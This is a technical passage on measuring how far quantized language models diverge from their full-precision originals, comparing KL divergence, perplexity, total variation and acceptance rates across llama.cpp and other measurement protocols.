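where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the output distribution reacts to each pair of weights. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applies the same expansion to changes in a model's input, using the closed form of the matrix for logits, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}$. Putting the logit changes $\delta$ into the quadratic form with that matrix gives back half the variance. For a model with billions of weights, nobody can store the full matrix over all of them. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) therefore drops the cross terms, which leaves $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}e_i^2$. This has the same form as the sum that llama.cpp's importance matrix minimizes, with Fisher information in place of the average squared input. The average Fisher information also varies considerably from tensor to tensor,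 which is a reason to give some tensors more bits than others.

In Felicio's tests with random noise, the quadratic approximation held up to about 0.25 nats, and higher-order terms became noticeable beyond that. Builds above this level require the exact formula.

### Whole replies

A reply is a sequence of tokens, and a model's probability for it is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the original's and the build's probabilities over whole replies. The logarithm of $P(y)/Q(y)$ is then a sum of one log ratio per token. Averaging over replies sampled from the original turns each log ratio into the divergence at its position, which gives the chain rule:

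$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs up to and including the token that ends the reply. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it ranges over all possible beginnings of a reply, so *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) estimates it from samples.

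At 0.026 nats per token, the divergence over a 400-token reply adds up to 10.4 nats, so the quantized model gives a typical reply from the original about 1/33,000 of the probability that the original gave it. This doesn't necessarily mean the quantized model's answers are worse, because a question can have very many acceptable answers, and a model that prefers slightly different wordings can give any particular one much less probability.

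The chain rule averages per-token divergence over prefixes that the original model generated. Mean KL on Wikipedia text is also an average of exact per-token divergences, but over prefixes written by people. Multiplying that mean by 400 gives the divergence over 400-token replies only if the average divergence per token is the same on both kinds of text.

### When extra negative log-likelihood estimates KL

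Negative log-likelihood is the quantity that perplexity averages over a text. The difference between the build's value and the original's at position $t$ is

$$d_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}$$

where $x_t$ is the token in the text. If the original sampled that token from $p_t$, the expected value of $d_t$ is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$. So one can estimate mean KL from the extra negative log-likelihood that a build gives to text sampled from the original, without comparing full distributions at all.

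The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the three-token example, $d_t$ is 0.134 with probability 0.80, −0.383 with probability 0.15 and −0.470 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 0.026, and its standard deviation is about eight times as large, at 0.216. Even if every position looked like this one, it would take about 7,000 tokens to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean. Since the variance of $d_t$ is about twice the divergence, the same relative precision takes about $200/\mathrm{KL}$ tokens, or 200,000 for a build at 0.001 nats. The builds closest to the original therefore need the most text, and with too little text the estimate can come out negative.

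Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position removes this noise, because the sum doesn't depend on which token the original drew. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator never has a higher variance than the simple one. It needs no extra model runs, because each run already produces the full distribution. Their experiment compared a small model before and after fine-tuning on film reviews, but the proof applies to any two language models with the same vocabulary, including an original and its quantized version. The divergence still varies between positions, so the average over a short text remains uncertain.

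Extra negative log-likelihood does not estimate KL if the text comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the original's most likely token. In the three-token example, $d_t$ would then always be 0.134, five times the divergence. Another build, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03, has almost the same divergence, 0.026, but its $d_t$ on greedy text is −0.095 because it gives the first token a higher probability than the original does. On greedy text, the number reflects how much the probability of the original's top tokens has changed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports extra negative log-likelihood on replies that the original model wrote with greedy decoding, so those figures are not estimates of KL. The same problem arises when text is sampled at a lower temperature or only from the most likely tokens, because it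 no longer follows $p$.

### Why perplexity can stay flat

On human-written text, the average of $d_t$ also need not match the KL divergence, so perplexity can stay the same while KL divergence rises. The average of $d_t$ is the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, and it can be zero because gains at some positions offset losses at others. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so it cannot cancel out in this way.

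How far the gains and losses cancel depends on the text. Let $h$ be the frequencies with which people use the possible next tokens after a given passage. The formula for $\log(p_i/q_i)$ in terms of logits gives the expected value of $d_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_h[d_t] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_h[\delta]$$

The last two terms depend on whether the build raised the logits of tokens that people use more often than the original predicts. If it did, the log of perplexity rises by less than the divergence, or even falls. In the three-token example, suppose people use the tokens 75%, 18.5% and 6.5% of the time, halfway between the two models' probabilities. The average of $d_t$ is then −0.001, so the build's perplexity is about 0.1% lower than the original's despite a divergence of 0.026 nats. Perplexity would be 2.6% higher if people's choices matched the original's probabilities,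 and 2.8% lower if they matched the build's.

Dutta and colleagues demonstrate the cancellation by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed the same, but the generated text became worse as the noise grew. Noise can average exactly to zero on human text, but not on text sampled from the original model. Both models' probabilities add up to one, so the average of $q_i/p_i$ under $p$ is exactly 1, and the average of the negative logarithm of that ratio is positive unless the models agree. This second average is the KL divergence, the net loss in log-probability that remains after gains and losses cancel on the original's own text.

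This also helps explain the close correlation that Kawrakow found between mean KL and the logarithm of perplexity. If logit errors are unrelated to the original's mistakes about human text, the last two terms of the formula average out to roughly zero over many positions, and both measures give nearly the same number. But those terms are proportional to the logit errors, while the divergence is proportional to their square. As the errors shrink, even a slight relationship between them and the original's mistakes can make those terms larger than the divergence. Perplexity is therefore most likely to mislead when used to compare very accurate builds.

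### Top-1 agreement, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The simplest alternative to KL divergence is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It measures how often the two models would pick the same token under greedy decoding given the same context, but it counts a switch between two nearly tied tokens the same as a complete reversal, and it ignores changes among lower-ranked tokens.

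Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the three-token example, the total variation distance is $(0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03)/2 = 0.10$, so turning one distribution into the other means moving 10% of the probability. This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of next tokens. If the original produces a digit 40% of the time at some position, a quantized model at a distance of 0.10 does so between 30% and 50% of the time.

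Helcig and colleagues prefer to report the complement of this distance, which they call the expected acceptance rate:

$$\mathrm{EAR} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

The name comes from speculative decoding with random sampling. The fast model proposes a token from $q$, and the larger model accepts it with probability $p_i/q_i$, or always if $p_i \ge q_i$. Each token is proposed with probability $q_i$, so the overall chance of acceptance is $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$. In the three-token example this is 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90.

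An expected acceptance rate of 0.90 means that the two models write the same token 90% of the time only under "optimal coupling", a way of drawing both tokens together so that they match as often as possible. With independent draws, the two models in the example would agree only 59.7% of the time. Two independent draws from the original would agree just 66.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from sampling, not quantization. Even optimal coupling, applied to one pair of tokens at a time with a rate of 0.99 for every token, would give identical 400-token replies less than 2% of the time.

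Qamar and colleagues use total variation alongside Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions. It cannot exceed one bit, or 0.693 nats, because $m_i$, the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, is at least half of each. For similar distributions it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it adds little information when a quantized model stays close to the original.

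The measures disagree about which of the three changes described so far is the largest.

| | Probability moves away from the first token | Near-tie reverses | Rare option nearly vanishes |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Original | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Build | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.9999, 0.0001 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, nats | 0.0259 | 0.0008 | 0.0362 |
| Jensen–Shannon, nats | 0.0067 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
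| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0099 |
| Expected acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.9901 |
| Same first choice | yes | no | yes |

The near-disappearance of the rare option is the largest of the three changes by KL divergence but the smallest by total variation, since only about 1% of the probability moves. Only the reversed near-tie affects top-1 agreement, and it is the smallest change by KL divergence.

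### Converting KL into total variation

Pinsker's inequality gives one fixed relation between the measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With KL in nats, the upper bound on total variation is 0.114 in the three-token example, where the true value is 0.10. For the reversed near-tie, the bound is 0.02, which is almost exact. For the vanishing option, the bound is 0.135 and the true value is 0.0099. Helcig and colleagues call the bound loose, which is fair for changes like this last one.

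Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages over a text, but it becomes looser because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots. Felicio measured the slack from both the inequality itself and the averaging. Across 42 combinations of model and text, mean total variation was between 0.44 and 0.51 times the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}$, where the inequality allows up to 0.71. The average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}$ was about 0.75 times the square root of mean KL on Wikipedia text, but only 0.38 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a few tokens account for most of the divergence. By these ratios, a mean KL of 0.02 nats would correspond to a mean total variation of roughly 0.05 on Wikipedia text and 0.025 on GSM8K, while Pinsker's limit is 0.10 for both.

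KL divergence and expected acceptance rate can also rank two builds differently. Helcig and colleagues computed both over the original's ten most likely tokens for 4-bit builds made with QTIP, a more elaborate quantization method. The Llama-3.1-8B build had a KL divergence of 0.0172 nats and an expected acceptance rate of 0.9519. The Llama-3.3-70B build had a higher divergence, 0.0244 nats, but a slightly higher acceptance rate, 0.9544.

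Total variation alone puts no upper limit on KL divergence. Helcig and colleagues observe that an acceptance rate of at least 0.99 generally comes with a divergence far below 0.01 nats, but this pattern in the builds they measured does not always hold. In the example of the vanishing option, the acceptance rate is just above 0.99 and the divergence is 0.036 nats.

### From tokens to answers

Many different tokens can lead to the same answer. A model may begin an affirmative reply with "Yes", "yes" or "Sure", and moving probability among these changes the token distribution without changing the answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into answers can never increase total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $K(a\mid v)$ be the probability that token $v$ counts as answer $a$. For total variation, the proof is a single application of the rule that the absolute value of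 a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

$$\sum_a\Big|\sum_v K(a\mid v)(p_v - q_v)\Big| \le \sum_v |p_v - q_v|\sum_a K(a\mid v) = \sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

KL divergence has the same property, by the log-sum inequality. If the first two tokens in the three-token example are "Yes" and "yes" and the third is "No", the original answers yes 95% of the time and the build 92%. Grouping the tokens by answer reduces total variation from 0.10 to 0.03 and KL divergence from 0.0259 to 0.0070. If only the first token meant yes and the other two meant no, total variation would stay at 0.10, because no probability would move between tokens with the same answer.

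The theorem also justifies a common shortcut. Felicio compares the original model's 64 most likely tokens individually and merges the rest into one. This can lower the result but never raise it. Using the full vocabulary typically raised KL divergence by only 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%.

Two models can have close answer distributions and still give different answers, as the reversed near-tie shows. For answers that take many tokens to write, the theorem applies to the distribution over whole replies, where the divergence may already be several nats. Total variation is never more than 1, and Pinsker's limit on it exceeds 1 once KL is above 2 nats, so for long replies the two results together may not limit how far apart the answer distributions are.

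### The objection about rare tokens

Qamar and colleagues object that KL divergence has no upper limit and that mismatches on low-probability tokens can dominate it. The example of the vanishing option supports this objection, because its divergence is larger than in the example where 10% of the probability moves, even though it affects at most one draw in a hundred.

The lack of an upper limit is less of a problem than it seems, because the original's probability multiplies every log ratio. If the build in that example made the rare option a million times rarer instead of a hundred times, the divergence would rise only from 0.036 to 0.13 nats. The size of the logit errors also limits the divergence. If $R$ is the difference between the largest and the smallest change in any logit, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the divergence is at most $R^2/8$, or 0.125 nats when $R = 1$.

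KL divergence is infinite only if the quantized model gives exactly zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the original. Softmax never produces a zero in exact arithmetic, but a program can introduce zeros by keeping only the most likely tokens and setting the rest to zero. The infinite value is then an error in the calculation, not a property of the quantized model, and merging the discarded tokens into one avoids it.

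Whether KL divergence's sensitivity to rare tokens is a defect depends on how the model is used. Total variation is the better guide for someone who reads one reply at a time, because an option that vanishes from one position in a hundred hardly matters to them. But if someone draws thousands of replies to find an unusual solution or a rare failure, a hundredfold drop in its probability may be the most important change, even though it barely affects total variation.

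When KL divergence is averaged over a text, a few positions with very large divergences can determine the mean. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) describes the same problem for whole sequences: if rare sequences dominate the mean, it may not stabilize as the sample grows, but ratios computed on a fixed set of sequences remain accurate. Comparing two quantized models by their mean KL on the same text is therefore safer than using different texts.

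## How the divergence is measured in practice

### Two passes over one text

The usual tool is llama.cpp's `llama-perplexity`, which compares the models in two passes, a feature Kawrakow added. According to the tool's documentation, *Perplexity*, the first pass saves the original model's next-token distributions to a file, and the second compares a quantized build's distributions with them. The two models never have to be in memory at once, and each further build of the same model needs only the second pass.

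The usual text is the WikiText-2 test set, which Nikolić and colleagues use in chunks of 512 tokens by default. The model processes each chunk separately, so it makes its first predictions with almost no context. llama.cpp therefore scores only the second half of each chunk, where at least 256 tokens precede every prediction. That leaves 255 scored positions per chunk, because no token follows the last one in the chunk.

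Choices like this one can change perplexity more than quantization does. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that separate chunks make perplexity look worse because the model has little context at many positions. In its GPT-2 example, perplexity is 19.44 with separate chunks of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 when the window moves forward by 512 tokens at a time. This is a 15% difference for the same model and text, while converting Llama 3 8B to Q4_K_M changes perplexity by only 2.8%. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) accordingly treats input length as a variable to test, for quantized models as well.

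The saved file for Llama 3 8B is 37 GB. It holds a 16-bit number for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, at each of about 144,000 scored positions, a count inferred from the uncertainties that llama.cpp prints. (The documentation lists the size as 37 GiB, but the arithmetic fits GB.) The file for Llama 2 is about 11 GB because its vocabulary is a quarter of the size. In an earlier version of the code, the stored numbers are log-probabilities on a scale that ends 16 nats below the most likely token, and the sum leaves out tokens whose probability under the original model is below about one in nine million.

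Comparing the original model with its own saved file shows how exact the measurement is, since the result should be zero. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.00055 nats. llama.cpp's documentation attributes this to the 16-bit storage, but the steps between stored values are only about 0.00024 nats, far too fine to produce such a divergence. The same documentation reports lower values of 0.00037 nats for an 8-bit build of Llama 2 and 0.000025 nats for two 16-bit copies of Llama 3 8B in different number formats. A more likely cause is a difference in arithmetic between the run that saved the file and the run compared with it. The error matters for very accurate builds, such as the 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B, whose measured divergence of 0.0014 nats is only two and a half times as large.

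### Reading the output

The documentation reports these results for Q4_K_M builds of two models. Here $p$ is the probability of the token that comes next in the text, and $\Delta p$ is the build's $p$ minus the original's, in percentage points.

| Output | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Perplexity, build divided by original | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| Mean KL, nats | 0.0127 ± 0.0001 | 0.0313 ± 0.0002 |
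| Mean $\Delta p$ | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Root mean square of $\Delta p$ | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Median $\Delta p$ | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles of $\Delta p$ | −11.4, +7.8 | −19.6, +12.1 |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of $\Delta p$ | −26.4, +17.5 | −56.1, +27.1 |
| Top-1 agreement | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The printed uncertainty of the mean KL is its standard error, the standard deviation of the per-position values divided by the square root of their number. For Llama 3 8B, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 nats, three times the mean. Since no value can be negative, most must lie well below the mean and a few far above it. The documentation says the calculation assumes a Gaussian distribution. Individual values cannot follow one, but this has little effect on an average over 144,000 of them. The dependence between neighbouring positions in the same article is a more serious problem,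 because it probably makes the true uncertainty larger than the printed one. The printed uncertainty also applies only to text of this kind.

Estimates from less text are noisier. The tool described in *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* has a short mode that uses about 50 short prompts and a long mode that uses 32 chunks of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, again scoring the second half of each chunk. If the divergence varied as much as it does for Llama 3 8B, the standard error would be about 1.6% of the mean in the long mode and about 9% in the short mode, assuming 20 tokens per prompt. The short mode could therefore easily rank two similar builds in the wrong order.

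The program also prints the median, the maximum and several percentiles of the per-position KL. For the two 16-bit copies of Llama 3 8B, the median was 0.000013 nats, the mean 0.000025, the 99th percentile 0.00022 and the maximum 0.012. (The documentation lists the 99th percentile twice, where the program should have printed the 90th once. llama.cpp's *fix KLD percentile output* later corrected this.) Modular's *logit comparison*, a guide to checking that a model gives the same output in different software, advises reading the maximum together with the average. If only the maximum is high, one position diverges a lot, while if both are high, the difference is systematic. Percentiles are steadier for comparing builds, because the maximum depends on a single position out of thousands.

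In the table, the median $\Delta p$ is practically the same for both models, and at the typical position neither build noticeably changes the probability of the correct token. But at one position in a thousand, the Llama 3 build lowers that probability by at least 56 percentage points, twice as much as the Llama 2 build does. The means of $\Delta p$, −0.60 and −0.42, barely reflect this. For Q6_K, the mean is closer to zero for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 (−0.007 against −0.035), even though Llama 3's losses at the 0.1st percentile are larger (16.6 points against 9.1). Mean KL, in which gains and losses cannot cancel, does rank Llama 2's builds as closer to their original. High percentiles are also incomplete, since a 99th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst 1% of positions are.

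According to the documentation, symmetric percentiles of $\Delta p$ mean that quantization is just adding noise, while losses much larger than the gains mean that the model is getting worse. This test is weakened by the fact that a probability near 1 has more room to fall than to rise, so even symmetric noise in the logits can produce lopsided percentiles. For example, suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95. If noise raises that token's logit by 1 relative to the others, the probability rises by 3 percentage points, but if noise lowers it by 1, the probability falls by 7.5.

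### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Full distributions take more space to store as vocabularies grow. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models that Nikolić and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so a full distribution at 16 bits per token takes about 485 KB, and a million positions would take about 500 GB. They instead store only the 60 most likely tokens at each position, with 32 bits for each token's number and 32 for its log-probability. This takes 480 bytes per position, about a thousandth of the space. They argue that little is lost, because a program generating text practically never draws the other tokens.

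Their version of the divergence first rescales each model's top $k$ probabilities so that they add up to one. It then sums over $S_p$, the original's top $k$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \sum_{i \in S_p} \tilde p_i\,\big(\log \tilde p_i - \log \tilde q_i\big)$$

If a token in the original's list is missing from the build's list, the build gives it a probability of zero after the rescaling, which would make the sum infinite. Nikolić and colleagues therefore replace its log-probability with a floor of −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.000045.

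The floor works well only if the lists are long. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09, and the build gives them 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11. The true divergence is 0.004 nats. With $k = 2$, the second token drops out of the build's list, and using the floor for it gives a divergence of 0.95 nats. With $k = 60$, the tokens at the end of the list are usually so unlikely that a missing one has little effect. A missing token with a rescaled probability of 0.0001 adds less than 0.0001 nats, and one with a rescaled probability below the floor slightly lowers the total.

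localbench uses a different floor. It compares the models on every token that appears in either model's top 40. If a token is missing from one list, localbench assigns it the lowest log-probability in that list minus 2, which is about a seventh of the least likely listed token's probability. With lists of two tokens, this rule would give the example above a divergence of 0.19 nats. Lists of 40 make the discrepancy much smaller, but the size of the error still depends on the rule.

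localbench needs a floor because it gets its data through an interface that returns only the top 40 tokens. In a two-pass measurement, the build's full distribution is available during the second pass, so the program can look up its probability for any token in the original's list. Felicio's method of merging all remaining tokens into one does this, and it gives the correct 0.004 nats in the example. Nikolić and colleagues defend their floor as a way to detect probability that has moved outside the original's list. Merging the rest detects that as well, without an arbitrary constant.

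### Scoring only the reply

A chat model has to write its replies but not the user's prompts, so an average over all positions can include many predictions that the model would never have to make. If a prompt has 900 tokens and the reply 100, the reply accounts for only a tenth of the positions in the average. Nikolić and colleagues also measure a reply-only divergence. They run each model over the prompt and reply as one sequence, so the prompt still serves as context, but average only over the positions that predict a reply token. Both models receive the same reply, which by default is one that the BF16 original wrote but can also be a prepared answer.

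This comes closer to measuring what happens when people use the model. If the replies are sampled from the original, the average also estimates the per-token terms in the chain rule, but not if they are prepared answers or greedily decoded. Even with sampled replies, both models always continue from the original's words, so the measurement never covers how a quantized model continues after choosing a different word.

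### The text matters

The same build can have a low mean KL on one text and a high one on another, partly because equal logit errors cause more divergence where the original model spreads probability over several plausible tokens. Program code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) contain many tokens that the syntax largely determines, such as closing brackets and field names. These lower the average even if the build diverges a lot at the few tokens that specify a function or value. Chat allows more freedom in wording. It also uses special markers around each message, which raw Wikipedia text lacks, so a test on WikiText-2 does not measure a chat model's divergence in the format it was trained to use.

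It is harder to predict whether other scripts and long documents raise or lower the divergence. A tokenizer may split a Korean or Arabic word into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to guess. But if the calibration text was mostly English, the rounding may be less suited to Korean or Arabic text. In a long document, names and phrases recur, which makes them easier to predict, but each prediction also draws on thousands of intermediate results that the quantized model computed with rounded weights.

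localbench's test set is an attempt to cover this range. It has about 250,000 tokens in six categories: coding, general chat, tool calling, science, non-Latin scripts, and documents of up to about 30,000 tokens. Each sample is a conversation, formatted with the template from the model's official release. localbench then measures the divergence on the tokens of this input and not on newly generated text, which is the opposite of the reply-only method. If every token counts equally, one document of 30,000 tokens makes up 12% of the result.

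The resulting values are higher than the 0.01 to 0.03 nats reported elsewhere for Q4_K_M. localbench attributes this to its longer, realistic inputs. That is plausible, but its method also differs from the usual one in chat format and the treatment of missing tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes. The description names the categories of text but not the texts themselves, which makes it hard to tune a build to the test but also hard to reproduce the figures.

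### When the calibration text resembles the test

Calibrating a quantized build on text similar to the test set can make its measured divergence lower than it would be on other text. In llama.cpp's published results, the importance matrices come from WikiText and the test set is WikiText-2. For the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 8B, a matrix made from 10 million tokens lowers mean KL by 10%, from 0.0313 to 0.0282 nats. The test set has fewer than 300,000 tokens, so most of the calibration text must come from other articles. But those articles are still encyclopedia prose, and the improvement may be smaller on code or chat.

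The same results are also evidence against a strong effect of this kind. For the much smaller Q2_K format, a matrix made from 1,000 tokens achieves about 96% of the improvement that 10 million tokens bring. A thousand tokens contain little information specific to Wikipedia, so the matrix probably records mainly which inputs tend to be large on almost any text. Testing builds with and without the matrix on both WikiText-2 and an unrelated text would measure the bias directly, by showing whether the improvement is smaller on the unrelated text.

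### Why figures from different protocols do not compare

Three methods that all report a "mean KL divergence" differ in almost every respect.

| | Text | Scored positions | Tokens compared | Missing tokens |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| llama.cpp | WikiText-2, usually in chunks of 512 | second half of each chunk | nearly all | none |
| Nikolić and colleagues, reply-only | prompts with replies | replies | original's top 60 | log-probability of −10 |
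| localbench | conversations in six categories | the whole input | both models' top 40 | lowest listed log-probability minus 2 |

Results also vary with the direction of the divergence, its unit (nats or bits) and any smoothing of the probabilities. Modular, for example, mixes a small constant into every probability in both distributions before comparing them. Implementation details also have a strong effect, according to llama.cpp's documentation. The number format of the reference model matters much less, since the two 16-bit copies of Llama 3 8B diverge by only 0.000025 nats.

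A build listed at 0.05 nats on one page may be closer to its original than a build listed at 0.02 on another. Ranking them requires running both against the same reference on the same tokens, with the same program and settings. Even then, comparing builds of different models is risky, because one model may be more certain of its predictions on the test text.

### A scale in bits per byte

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50 most downloaded models from an earlier collection with their quantized versions. The median divergence was 0.44 bits per byte of text for 8-bit quantization and 0.49 for 4-bit. These figures differ from the other published ones by more than a difference in units can explain.

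They did not compare next-token distributions. For each model, they computed the log-probability of each of 10,000 whole texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, with an average length of 972 bytes. They then subtracted each model's average over the texts and each text's average over the models, and took half the mean squared difference between the two models' results. The averages over the models cancel when one compares two models. What remains is half the variance, across texts, of the change in log-probability:

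$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_s(D_s), \qquad D_s = \log P(x_s) - \log Q(x_s)$$

Here $P(x_s)$ and $Q(x_s)$ are the probabilities that the original and quantized models assign to text $s$. Dividing by the average length and by $\log 2$ gives bits per byte.

This is the half-variance approximation again, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. It works if the texts are samples from the original model and the change in log-probability is the sum of many small, independent contributions. But people wrote the texts in the Pile, and quantization may affect some kinds of text much more than others. The estimate depends on how much a build's losses vary across texts. A build that lost exactly 10 nats on every text would get an estimate of zero, while one that lost 100 nats on a tenth of the texts and nothing on the rest would get 0.67 bits per byte, even though both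 lost an average of 10 nats, or 0.015 bits per byte.

The medians make little sense as average divergences per token. At about four bytes per token, the 8-bit median of 0.44 bits per byte would be 1.8 bits per token, which would give an 8-bit build more than three times the original's perplexity on text sampled from the original. In llama.cpp's tests of Llama 3 8B, the 8-bit build raises perplexity on WikiText-2 by 0.04%, and its mean KL divergence converts to about 0.0005 bits per byte. Kishino and colleagues used other quantization methods, but that can hardly explain a factor of nearly 900. The Q4_K_M build in llama.cpp's tests also diverges 23 times as much as the 8-bit build, while Kishino and colleagues' two medians are almost equal. By their medians, 8-bit quantization even changes a model more than fine-tuning does (0.40), or retraining a small model from a different random starting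 point (0.12).

One paper describes the effect of quantization as a structured perturbation because it shifts related models in nearly the same direction. Among eight Llama 2 models, the changes under 8-bit quantization had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. A systematic difference in software or settings between the original and quantized models would also produce a common shift that hardly depends on the number of bits. That explanation is only a guess, but running each original model with the same software and settings as its quantized version would test it.

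## How divergence grows as memory shrinks

KL values measured under different protocols are not comparable, so a curve of divergence against size has to come from one model, one text and one program. llama.cpp's documentation has a long series of such measurements for Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2. The table below shows its main builds without an importance matrix. The last column is the drop in KL from the next smaller build divided by the extra memory. One GiB is about 1.07 GB.

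| Build | Size, GiB | Bits per weight | Mean KL, nats | Top-1 agreement | KL removed per extra GiB |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 8.5 | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 0.002 |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.6 | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 0.007 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.33 | 5.7 | 0.0108 | not listed | 0.027 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 4.9 | 0.0313 | 91.9% | 0.084 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 4.0 | 0.1019 | not listed | 0.44 |
| Q2_K | 2.96 | 3.2 | 0.4451 | 71.1% | |

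An extra GiB removes about 200 times as much divergence at the bottom of the table as at the top. Moving from Q4_K_M down to Q3_K_M saves 0.84 GiB and adds 0.071 nats of divergence, while moving up to Q5_K_M takes 0.75 GiB more and removes 0.021 nats. Each step multiplies the divergence by a broadly similar factor, so the bend that seems to appear near Q4_K_M on an ordinary scale mostly disappears on a logarithmic scale. The choice of Q4_K_M therefore depends on how much memory someone has and how much drift they can accept, rather than on the bend alone.

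The format names understate the number of bits per weight. Q2_K averages 3.2 bits, so the table includes no builds near 2 bits. Builds that small need an importance matrix, and even with one, IQ2_XXS (2.4 bits) diverges from the original by 0.81 nats and IQ1_S (2.0 bits) by 2.25 nats. IQ1_S has a perplexity of about 60, compared with 6.2 for the original.

Llama 2 7B diverges much less from its original. Its Q2_K build has a divergence of 0.109 nats, and its most likely token matches the original's 85.6% of the time, so it is about as close to its original as Llama 3's Q3_K_M. At each of the four levels that llama.cpp lists for both models, Llama 3's divergence is 2.5 to 4 times as high. The two models are nearly the same size, so the number of bits cannot explain the gap. Llama 3 was trained for much longer and has a larger vocabulary, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of those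 two differences.

### A factor of four per bit

Theory predicts the shape of the curve. Taking one bit away from every code roughly doubles the rounding errors, so the divergence should quadruple while the errors are small:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b - 1) \approx 4\,\mathrm{KL}(b)$$

Helcig and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used GPTQ with asymmetric grids to quantize every layer to the same width, at each width from 4 to 8 bits. Scales and offsets add 0.16 bits.

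| Bits per weight | Mean KL, nats | Expected acceptance rate |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 8.16 | 0.0001 | 0.992 |
| 7.16 | 0.0004 | 0.989 |
| 6.16 | 0.0017 | 0.988 |
| 5.16 | 0.0068 | 0.964 |
| 4.16 | 0.0277 | 0.938 |

KL roughly quadruples with each bit removed, as predicted. Another table in the same paper gives 0.0369 nats for what looks like the same 4-bit configuration, so the absolute values are less reliable than the pattern. The acceptance rate is less regular. Its loss should roughly double with each bit removed, because total variation grows in proportion to small errors rather than their square, but the rate barely changes between 6 and 7 bits.

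In llama.cpp's series, KL divergence grows by a factor of about 3.7 for each bit removed between Q5_K_M and Q3_K_M, close to the prediction. The factor rises to nearly 6 between Q3_K_M and Q2_K, where the errors are no longer small. Between Q8_0 and Q6_K it is only about 2, which suggests that something other than weight rounding adds to the divergence of the most accurate builds. Part of it is measurement error, which also appears when llama.cpp compares the original with its own saved file. Yang and colleagues found another source of error in the number format of the logits. Converting them from FP16 to BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, before computing KL changed the reported values for 8-bit quantization by 31% to 124%.

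A similar flattening appears in Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model. These builds are for MLX, a framework for Apple computers, and were tested on 32 windows of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2. Bits per weight are calculated from the file sizes, and the BF16 original is 55.56 GB. There are no figures for top-1 agreement.

| Build | Size, GB | Bits per weight | Mean KL, nats | Median KL, nats |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
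| Plain 8-bit | 29.50 | 8.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0006 |
| Mixed precision, labelled 4-bit | 26.19 | 7.5 | 0.0592 | 0.0073 |
| Plain 6-bit | 22.78 | 6.6 | 0.0287 | 0.0020 |
| Plain 4-bit | 16.05 | 4.6 | 0.1132 | 0.0218 |

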